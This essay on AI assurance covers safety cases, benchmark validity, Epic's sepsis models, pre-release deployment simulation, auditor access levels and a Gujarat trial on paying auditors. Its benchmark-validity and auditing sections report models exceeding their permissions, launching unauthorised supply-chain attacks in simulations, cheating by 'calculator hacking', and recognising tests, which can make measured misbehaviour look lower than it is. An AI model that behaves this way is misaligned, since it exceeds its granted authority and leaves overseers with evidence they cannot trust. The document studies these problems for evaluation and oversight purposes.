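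The York critics' broader complaint is that developers usually start these cases after a model is finished. Safety engineers would start before training, when the developer can still change the data or the design. Habli helped to create AMLAS, so the critics have a stake in the older methods, but their point about timing is good. The argument for borrowing safety cases rests on their use in industries such as nuclear power, and it is weaker if AI developers use the name without following those industries' practices.

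OpenAI has since moved some way towards this position. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, it says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. The paper's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves.

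In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards for each stage of a model's life. OpenAI keeps models in isolated computing environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and guards against misuse and misalignment after release. These safeguards could supply evidence for a safety case, but someone would still have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. How much outsiders could rely on that argument would depend on whether its reviewers were free to reject it against the company's wishes.

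### Cases written to confirm a decision

The most notorious safety case concerned the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up the fleet's safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ in an independent role. In *The Nimrod Review*, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) blamed that work in unusually harsh terms.

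Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The people involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork and missed the main dangers. Consultancy fees exceeded £3 million, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. He concluded that a competent case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

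AI developers face a similar temptation, because a company that has spent heavily on a model and announced a launch date will want a case that ends in approval. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases distort how people think about the evidence, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that building a proper case means collecting evidence about risks throughout development, and that Greenblatt's criticism applies to cases written at the end.

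Supporters' main remedies are independent challenge and an explicit list of defeaters, meaning doubts that could undermine the safety case. Independence alone seems not to be enough, since QinetiQ's involvement did not prevent the failure of the Nimrod aircraft's safety case. A written list of defeaters shows later readers which doubts someone investigated and which they dismissed. It would help more if the reviewer wrote the list and could refuse approval, because a developer can easily fill its own list with doubts it already knows how to answer.

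In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled recommending that safety cases be renamed "Risk Cases", which might discourage authors from starting with the conclusion. The defence ministry considered and rejected the idea, according to Feakins and colleagues.

### Putting a number on confidence

The app maker can't give a hospital manager a reliable overall probability that its narrowed claim is true. The two measured limits each have 95% confidence, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%, which leaves at least 90% confidence in both. But the case also depends on an auditor's sample of update records, a contract with the base model's supplier and a judgement that the test recordings resemble real visits, and nobody has a good way to turn all of these into probabilities.

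*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposed score, the number of defeaters resolved out of the total. The hospital's reviewer began with two out of four, and narrowing the claim raises that to three. If the app maker then added ten trivial doubts and answered them all, the score would become 13 out of 14, though the app would be no safer. The score also counts a doubt about a typo in the report the same as a doubt about doctors missing wrong doses.

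Bloomfield and Rushby accept that no single measurement can capture confidence. In their approach, the assessor judges the strength of the positive argument, the search for defeaters and the doubts that remain, and may use subjective probabilities for the first. This is less convenient than a percentage but probably more useful to the hospital, which can act on a named doubt, for example by asking for stronger proof that the supplier has not changed the base model.

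### Thin evidence that cases prevent accidents

Habli and colleagues, who are among the strongest supporters of safety cases, accept critics' point that there is a lack of robust evidence that they work as a form of regulation. Industries have adopted them because they seem sensible. According to *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer and prominent critic, also suggested that regulated companies had pushed for this style of regulation. Wilkinson replies that safety cases were neither cheap nor easy for companies and made them take much more responsibility for managing risk. This answers the suspicion about companies' motives but doesn't show that safety cases reduce accidents.

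Better evidence will be hard to get because major accidents are rare, and an industry that adopts safety cases after a disaster usually changes its equipment, training and inspections at the same time. Researchers could learn something sooner by planting known flaws in a set of AI safety cases and counting how many the reviewers find. One flaw could be relying on a trial in which doctors checked summaries sooner than they do in practice.

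## Whether test results predict real use

For its safety case, the app maker tested doctors who checked each summary right after the visit. The result was misleading for clinics where doctors sign some summaries hours later. Any test of the app itself could mislead in the same way. A hospital can base its decision mostly on test results if they predict harm in use. Otherwise, it has to rely more on audits, consultation and safety cases.

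### Three kinds of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Suppose the app maker advertises "accurate summaries" based on its dose test. An app that left out every penicillin allergy could still pass, because the test covers only doses. An accurate app could also fail if the scoring program treats "0.5 g" as an error where the script has "500 mg".

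Ecological validity is the degree to which a test resembles real use. A test has less of it when actors read scripts in a quiet room, because they don't talk over each other and few scripts have a doctor say "fifty" and then correct it to "fifteen".

Predictive validity is how well test scores predict outcomes. To check it, researchers might score 20 transcription apps on the dose test, count the wrong doses each one produces in clinics, and see whether the apps with the best scores made the fewest errors.

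A test can have one kind of validity without another. A recording of only "fifteen" and "fifty" over background noise doesn't resemble a medical visit, but it might rank the apps very well. Recordings of real visits would look more convincing but could still predict badly if they all came from one doctor with unusually clear speech. A hospital deciding whether to rely on the app needs predictive validity most. The other two kinds matter to it mainly as reasons to expect that a score will predict how the app performs in real use.

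### How benchmark makers support their scores

Many benchmark papers offer little evidence of any of the three. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from papers at six leading conferences, the latest from 2024. The researchers used keywords and a language model to narrow down 46,114 papers, then had 29 specialists choose the final set and answer the same questions about each paper.

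| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of the thing measured | 78.2% |
| Some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were of ideas that experts disagree on, such as "harmlessness". Many benchmark makers also used whatever questions were easiest to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that people can handle on paper, so a model's score would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

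The review's percentages are approximate, because agreement between two reviewers reading the same paper averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The percentages also describe how well researchers argued for their tests, and a poorly argued test may still predict real use well. Still, the review shows that a buyer cannot assume someone has checked whether a test predicts real use.

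Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that social scientists have long faced the same difficulty. Political scientists who measure democracy, for example, cannot observe it directly and do not all mean the same thing by it. Wallach and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, adapt a framework from political science with four levels: a broad concept, an explicit definition, an instrument and the resulting measurements.

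For the hospital app, the broad concept might be a "safe summary". The definition might be a summary that includes every fact the next clinician needs and adds nothing that nobody said. The instrument could be marking instructions for two pharmacists, and the measurement could be four omissions per hundred summaries. AI developers often go straight from the concept to the instrument, which hides their choice of definition inside a scoring program. Writing the definition down lets patients argue about it without reading code, so the framework gives them a way to take part in designing tests, as supporters of participation want.

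Wallach and colleagues add that a test valid in one setting may not be valid in another. The hospital's definition might work in adult clinics but fail in children's clinics, where a summary that omits the patient's weight can make a correctly transcribed dose useless. Their argument is about method, and they do not show that tests designed this way predict failures better.

### When two tests disagree

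Two checks from the social sciences need no data from real use. Convergent validity means that tests of the same trait should give similar results, and discriminant validity means that tests of different traits should not correlate too closely. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both to 56 AI benchmarks.

Two recent tests of GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, show why it matters whether tests of similar behaviour agree. OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran simulated cyber security exercises and counted unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain, such as planting malicious code that other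 people's programs would load. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that the new model made such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Both tests seem to measure whether a model stays within its authority, but they rank the same two models in opposite orders. Both results may be correct, because the tasks differed, AISI had switched off the filters that block cyber misuse, and another language model simulated everything that GPT-6 Astra encountered. "Staying within authority" is probably several traits, and a model can improve on one while getting worse on another. A buyer who had seen only the 0% result would have drawn a much broader conclusion than the test supported.

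### One right answer and sixteen in a row

A score can also mislead because it averages over attempts, whereas a hospital needs the app to work on every visit. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured this difference on questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 136 questions and three close variants of each, then asked each of 18 models all 544 questions six times.

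Models are usually scored on the share of single attempts they get right. A stricter score is the chance that a model gets a question and all its variants right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts but averaged 85.8% on the stricter score. Small differences on single attempts can become large ones on the stricter score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on the stricter score.

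GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on single attempts. If its errors were random, it would have answered correctly 16 times in a row only about 70% of the time (0.978 to the power of 16), but it did so 92.4% of the time. Its errors must therefore cluster on a few questions that it gets wrong almost every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions they never got right and half from questions they sometimes got right.

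An average error rate of 3% can come from random errors or consistent ones, and the difference affects which safeguard would help. If the hospital app sometimes mishears a dose at random, running it twice on each recording and comparing the summaries will catch many of the errors. But if it always mishears one drug name in one accent, both summaries will contain the same mistake.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had already made at least one model fail, so their figures do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary work. On the original versions of the 136 questions, a single person answered correctly 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models did on a single try. But the models had the most trouble with images, which people found easiest in the wider pool of questions. A supervisor who expects a machine to make human mistakes may therefore look for errors in the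 wrong places.

### When a model recognises the test

Some language models show signs of recognising when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This is a concern for the people who test them. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, October 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when people were testing it. The research group Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of its samples from GPT-6 Astra at a high reasoning setting, according to the news site Forkast. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), the safety report for its next models, listed among its main findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more such signs than GPT-6 Astra.

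Suppose a model oversteps its authority in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 40% of test tasks as tests, the measured rate will be 0.6%. If a later version has the same 1% rate in real use but recognises 95% of test tasks, its measured rate will be 0.05%. The later version would look 12 times safer, and its real rate would be 20 times the measured one.

The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's results. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, and he takes this as a sign that alignment has worsened because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. His inference depends on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. A model might recognise a test and act as it would have anyway. It might also suspect a test during real work, and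 then the distortion would depend on how much more often it suspects one during actual tests. Counting how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning can't settle this, because it may recognise a test without writing so.

In September, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that the absence of observed failures in testing "does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should weigh it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

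The problem is most serious for tests of whether a model will deceive its users or break rules. It affects a dose test less, because the app has to transcribe "fifteen" correctly whether or not the doctor is an actor. The hospital could reduce the risk further by using recordings of real visits, with the patients' consent.

### A sepsis model in real hospitals

Some of the best evidence on how developers' figures compare with results in use comes from medicine. In 2018 Epic, an American supplier of hospital record systems, released a model to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Based on studies at three sites, Epic reported that the model had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC measures how well a model distinguishes patients who develop sepsis from those who do not, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

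Outside researchers then tested the model on other hospitals' patients. The *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combines three of their studies, with a total cohort of 922,754, and finds an AUC of 0.65. Results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, so the model did worse than chance in at least one evaluation.

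One possible reason is that the model used antibiotics as a warning sign. Doctors often give antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by repeating their suspicions. This is a failure of construct validity, because the score partly measured the doctors' judgment.

Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. The table shows the researchers' results with each site's alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

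| Health system | AUC per visit | Alert threshold (0–100) | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Scores over the threshold for each one followed by sepsis within four hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 69 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 60 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 24 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 43 |

This time, three of the four sites matched or beat the developer's figures, and Michigan fell just short. The revised model also outperformed the original at every site. But hospitals could learn little from the AUC about what using the model would be like. At least 74% of flagged patients did not develop sepsis as the researchers defined it. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so a hospital that did not silence repeat alerts could get dozens of alerts for each one that came shortly before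 sepsis. A threshold that worked well at Emory would also have missed many more cases at Michigan.

The AUCs also leave out some of the sickest patients. Following Epic's advice, the researchers excluded people who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour and before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

The alerts could also have affected the outcome the study measured, because its definition of sepsis depended partly on doctors ordering cultures and antibiotics, which an alert might prompt them to do. The effect was probably small, since recorded sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels. The study measured how well the model predicted sepsis, so a hospital would still need to find out whether the alerts helped patients.

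### The case for improving the tests

Supporters of testing can take encouragement from Epic's second model. Outside measurement exposed the first model's weaknesses, Epic changed its method, and a later measurement confirmed the improvement. Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity to test things nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and they kept testing while they worked out better methods.

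Defenders of testing can also reply that some other forms of assurance make no predictions to check. Because Epic gave figures for its first sepsis model, researchers could show that they did not carry over to other hospitals. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't forecast an error rate, so no number of wrong doses would prove it wrong. This argument is fair against certificates and consultations, but less so against a safety case with a numerical claim, such as the app maker's limit of one wrong dose in 10,000 summaries. It also doesn't help a hospital that has to decide before anyone has checked the figures. As of August 2025, seven years after Epic's first sepsis model appeared, more than 100 health care organisations were still using it.

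OpenAI has tried to check more directly its own forecasts of how often a model will misbehave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compared the rates. The work covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, and for GPT-5.4 they fixed their main predictions before looking at the outcomes.

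When a behaviour's real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and both methods applied, the simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. A more common test, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, did so 54% of the time, little better than chance. In the simulation, the new model also showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often as in real use, which suggests that realistic prompts can solve much of the problem of models recognising tests.

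Predicting the actual rates was harder. Forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so even a crude forecast would correlate well. In the GPT-5.4 study, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. It did better than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its worst forecast, for a form of cheating called "calculator hacking", was 1.7 cases per 100,000, while the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, including the software tools available to the model. Engineers may be able to fix these differences.

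The hospital should be cautious about applying these results to its app, because the researchers left out conversations that reached the model through other companies' products. They also used the same grader before and after release, so any misbehaviour it could not detect would be missing from both counts and would not show up as an error. Outsiders can repeat part of the work using a public collection of chats, which gave weaker but still informative forecasts.

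### What would settle the question

Williams and colleagues compared one kind of test with another. To learn how much weight tests deserve relative to audits and safety cases, researchers would need to collect the results of all three for many products before release. They would then record failures in real use, using a method the developers did not control, and see which kind of evidence had best identified the products that failed most.

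A study comparing test results with failures in real use would be difficult to do well. Failures that go unnoticed, such as a wrong dose, are not recorded, and careful companies may report more failures because they look harder. Products with very poor scores may never reach the market, which would make the tests look less predictive than they are. Researchers could not wait for enough catastrophes to compare, so anyone relying on a test to predict them would need an argument for why it should.

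One hospital could start by checking one product for common errors. The app maker claims that no more than one draft in 1,000 contains a wrong dose. If a pharmacist compared 500 randomly chosen drafts a month with their recordings, the hospital would have checked 6,000 after a year. Finding about six wrong doses would be consistent with the claim, but finding 20 would be very unlikely if the claim were true.

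## What assessors must see and who should pay them

The pharmacist can compare the app's drafts with the recordings because the hospital holds both. An outside assessor has to ask for almost everything. The app maker has its own test records, another company has the base model, and either can refuse to share. The company being assessed also usually pays the assessor, and it can hire a less thorough one the next year.

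Companies have good reasons to limit access, though a company with something to hide can give the same ones. Anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards. Training data may include patient records that privacy law protects, and export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing some technical details. Developers that share an auditor may fear that their secrets will reach a competitor. Brundage and colleagues want assessors to see far more than they do now, but they acknowledge all of these concerns.

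### What each kind of access can support

Assessors classify access by how far it goes beyond ordinary use. In the table, gray-box access includes black-box access, and white-box access includes both. Outside-the-box access is separate.

| Kind of access | What the assessor gets | What it could show about the hospital app |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Permission to send inputs and read outputs | How often the app gets doses wrong on the assessor's recordings |
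| Gray-box | A partial view inside, such as the probability the model gives each word | Whether an attacker could tell whose notes the app maker used for fine-tuning |
| White-box | The weights, the architecture and all the internal calculations | Whether an attack designed from the weights can extract patients' details |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, logs, documents and versions of the model without safeguards | Whether staff reran the dose test before every update |

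*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for an audit. Queries give concrete evidence about the system being examined, work on any kind of model and carry less risk for the company than deeper access. The results match the system's behaviour in practice only if the assessor reaches the same system that customers use and the model behaves the same way when it recognises a test, so the paper goes too far in saying that a match is guaranteed. Brundage and colleagues report that overloaded providers sometimes substitute a weaker model without telling the tester.

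However, failed attacks can't rule out a weakness. Auditors therefore need more than queries, as Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With the weights, a tester can calculate how each small change to an input would alter the output, which makes it much quicker to find an attack that works. The tester can also train the model further, which matters most for checking claims that a model can't do something dangerous. A model that refuses to explain how to make a toxin may still contain the knowledge, and a tester who can only send queries might wrongly conclude that it doesn't. A little extra training may remove the refusal.

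Assessors can learn things from documents and interviews that they can't learn from tests. If the app maker ran its dose test five times and published only the best result, an assessor would have to learn that from the company's logs or staff. But records can be wrong, and staff may describe the official procedure instead of what they actually do. An assessor can guard against this by rerunning some of the company's tests and comparing the results with its records.

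The access an assessor needs therefore depends on the claim. An assessor with enough recordings only needs to query the system to test whether at most one draft in 1,000 contains a wrong dose. The assessor needs the company's records to check that staff repeat the test before each update. Testing the claim that nobody could extract a patient's details requires access to the model's weights, and the claim would remain uncertain even then.

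At the start of 2026, few assessors of frontier models could do more than query them. According to Brundage and colleagues, most had the same access as ordinary users, and those who could test a model before its launch rarely got it more than a few weeks early. Some could send only a few queries, or found that the developer had updated the model halfway through testing. Companies often declined to promise not to train on the testers' questions, and such training could make the questions useless for later tests.

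### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence readers can place in an audit of a frontier developer. The level describes how sure the auditor is, so an audit at a high level could still conclude that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | What a favourable report could say | Rough cost |
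|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, with filters on and off, plus some internal documents and interviews, over weeks | Most of what the company says about itself | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyber attack | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Partial views inside key systems, samples of logs, records of decisions and interviews across the company, over months | That the unsampled areas resemble the sampled ones, and that nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its own release rules | $1 million or more |
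| AAL-3, high | All models, training data and relevant decisions, with monitoring over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware and sites, which several independent teams inspect without warning | That nobody has invented an unknown way round the checks | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

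Suppose a developer says it never releases a model that fails its cyber security test. At AAL-1, the auditor reads the policy, interviews a few staff and tests one model, but largely relies on the company's account of how it makes decisions. At AAL-2, the auditor also reruns some of the company's tests, reads the records of past releases and checks that the model being tested is the one customers use. At AAL-3, the auditor watches the next release decision as it happens and can look for models that skipped the test. At AAL-4, the auditor assumes that the company may be forging the evidence.

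Writing in January 2026, Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 "the peak of current practices" because only a few recent assessments had reached it. One was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude models. METR also read an unredacted version of a related safety document, so it could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. In October 2026, METR reported on a review at OpenAI that also gave it deep access to the company.

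The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Several of its contributors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more demand for audits. The paper describes the levels as "preliminary sketches" and the cost estimates as very uncertain. Nobody yet knows how many more problems an AAL-2 audit would find than an AAL-1 audit of the same company.

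### Why the two highest levels are not yet feasible

At AAL-3 and above, auditors need to know that the company has shown them everything important. This is very hard to establish, because a small act can have large consequences. An employee could switch off a safety feature or carry a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick.

Auditors could look for secret training runs by accounting for all of the company's computing. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which could run for 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If its records explain 70 million, a secret training run could have used no more than the other 2 million, and the auditor can consider how capable the resulting model might be. But this check could miss secret training if the company used chips it never declared or recorded the training as customer traffic. Researchers are developing "proof of training" methods that would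 let auditors verify how a company used its computing, but these need more work before auditors can use them on frontier models.

Auditors would also need continuous monitoring, since the company could change a system after an inspection. This monitoring would expose the information that companies most want to protect. Brundage and colleagues estimated that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but they said both dates were uncertain.

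### Access without disclosure

The simplest way to protect secrets is to have the auditor read sensitive files at the developer's offices, on a monitored computer and under a confidentiality agreement. Companies negotiating a merger do something similar with "clean teams", whose members see confidential data but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. A developer can also divide the material so that no single auditor sees all of it.

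Some auditors could work inside the company permanently, as American regulators do at nuclear plants and the largest financial institutions. The Center for Democracy & Technology lists embedding outside assessors among recent proposals for AI. Embedded assessors would see much more than visiting ones, but after several years beside the same engineers they might find it harder to criticise them.

Technical methods such as secure enclaves, which are sealed parts of computer chips, can protect both the developer and the tester. The developer loads an encrypted model into the enclave, and the tester loads encrypted questions. The chip runs a program both have approved and releases only the agreed result, such as a score. This hides the model's weights from the tester and the questions from the developer, who therefore can't train on them. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried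 this with software called PySyft, though only on small models that were not in commercial use.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else. The company first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint that commits it to one version of the model. It can then prove, for example, that this version meets a fairness threshold, and anyone can check the proof. The calculations are still too demanding for practical use at scale.

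These technical methods work for questions that both sides can specify in advance. Auditors would still need interviews and documents for questions that arise during the audit, such as why the company abandoned a test that an engineer mentioned.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do. A hospital can do the same when an app maker won't share its test records.

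### Legal protection for outside testers

A company could close the accounts of uninvited testers who break its terms of service, or sue them, and this discourages some useful work. A safe harbour is a promise, in law or in company policy, not to punish testers who follow certain rules. Software companies commonly make this promise to people who report security flaws.

Suppose a researcher extracts a real patient's details from the hospital app. Under the rules Brundage and colleagues propose, the researcher would have to report the leak responsibly and not misuse the data. In return, the app maker could not sue over the test or close the researcher's account.

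Invited auditors face legal risks too. A company might sue over an honest finding that hurt its share price, and an audit firm is usually much smaller than the developer it examines. Auditors might therefore turn down the riskiest systems, where their work would be most useful. Complete immunity would give auditors less reason to be careful, so the proposal protects only those who follow established best practice. It also warns against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm.

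### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran with the state's pollution regulator and reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to hire certified auditors, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in the air and waste water. Plants in the trial's comparison group paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A full set of measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost an auditor about 40,000 rupees, so auditors were probably often skipping measurements.

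The researchers randomly chose about half of the trial's 473 plants for a new system and assigned each of these an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the repeat checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

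| Result near the end of the second year | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings for airborne particles that fell just under the legal limit | 19% | 14% |
| Amount by which auditors overstated compliance, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat checks found 59% of readings above it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

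Average pollution was also lower at plants under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the fall was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within legal limits hardly changed, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for the worst offenders. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group enlarged the estimate, which drops to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings.

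The trial can't show how much each part of the new system contributed, because the researchers introduced most parts together. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests the pay had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings if nobody rechecked their work, and an auditor known for leniency would still attract clients without random assignment.

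### How far the trial carries over to AI

AI auditors who depend on the companies they examine have the same conflict of interest, which has also appeared in finance. Duflo and colleagues cite research comparing two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

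The repeat checks would be harder to copy for AI. In Gujarat, auditors and checkers measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods, but two AI testers might choose different attacks and honestly reach different conclusions about the same model. The developer might also change the model between the audit and the check, though it could keep an unchanged copy for the second tester.

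Random assignment needs enough auditors who can replace one another. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, whereas Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on assessing frontier AI at the start of 2026, many of them specialists in one kind of risk. Auditors also need time to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better in complex settings like this.

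The trial also dealt mainly with invented measurements, but an AI auditor can agree to a narrow scope and mislead readers without inventing anything. Randomly assigning auditors would not prevent this unless someone other than the company also set the scope. Better reports would also do little if nobody acted on them. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution because accurate readings could lead to their electricity being cut off.

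The reform would therefore suit routine checks of many similar products better than audits of a few frontier developers. If 50 companies sold transcription apps, a central fund could randomly assign testers to run a standard dose test, and a second team could repeat one test in five. The cost might also be acceptable, since Duflo and colleagues put the gross cost of the Gujarat reform at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive.

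### Remedies for conflicts of interest

| Remedy | What it changes | Difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of interests | Readers learn who paid the auditor and who holds shares in the developer | The auditor still wants to be hired again |
| Cooling-off periods | Staff must wait before moving between a developer and its auditor | Many of the few qualified people have recently worked for developers |
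| Limits on income from one client | The auditor can afford to lose the client | There are few frontier developers to share the business |
| Pooled or public funding | The developer no longer pays the auditor directly | Someone must set the charge and choose the auditors |
| Payment by insurers | The payer wants to know the true risk | Insurers may ignore harms they don't cover |
| An overseer of auditors | Poor work can cost an auditor its accreditation | The overseer needs legal powers, money and technical staff |

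Disclosure and cooling-off periods are the easiest remedies to introduce. A standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations formed in December 2025, already requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Brundage and colleagues would also bar lead auditors from owning shares directly in the company they examine. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts, they would let recent former employees work on narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor. Unlike the Gujarat reform, neither remedy changes who chooses and pays the auditor.

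Brundage and colleagues say research on other ways to pay auditors is urgent, but they do not recommend a particular method because there is little evidence about which would work best. At AAL-3, they would require the money to come from someone other than the audited company. It could come from an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator.

They also want an overseer modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. The new overseer would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. The law that created the American board still let companies choose and pay their auditors. Congress did not require companies to change auditors periodically, although three former heads of the securities regulator had supported such a rule. The board's inspectors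 have repeatedly raised concerns about inattention to detail and box-ticking.

An AI overseer could copy the most practical part of the Gujarat trial by having a second auditor, with the same access as the first, repeat a random sample of audits. If the overseer published the differences and penalised careless work, auditors would gain less from a reputation for leniency, even if companies still paid them.

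### The firms' reply

Accounting firms say they already have strong reasons to be honest. KPMG says users of SOC 2 and similar reports expect them to be "backed by the credibility of the accounting firm". It also says auditors have a professional duty to comply with independence standards. Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance, points to the profession's decades of work on standards for competence, independence and quality. A firm that issues careless reports can be sued and can lose its clients and licence.

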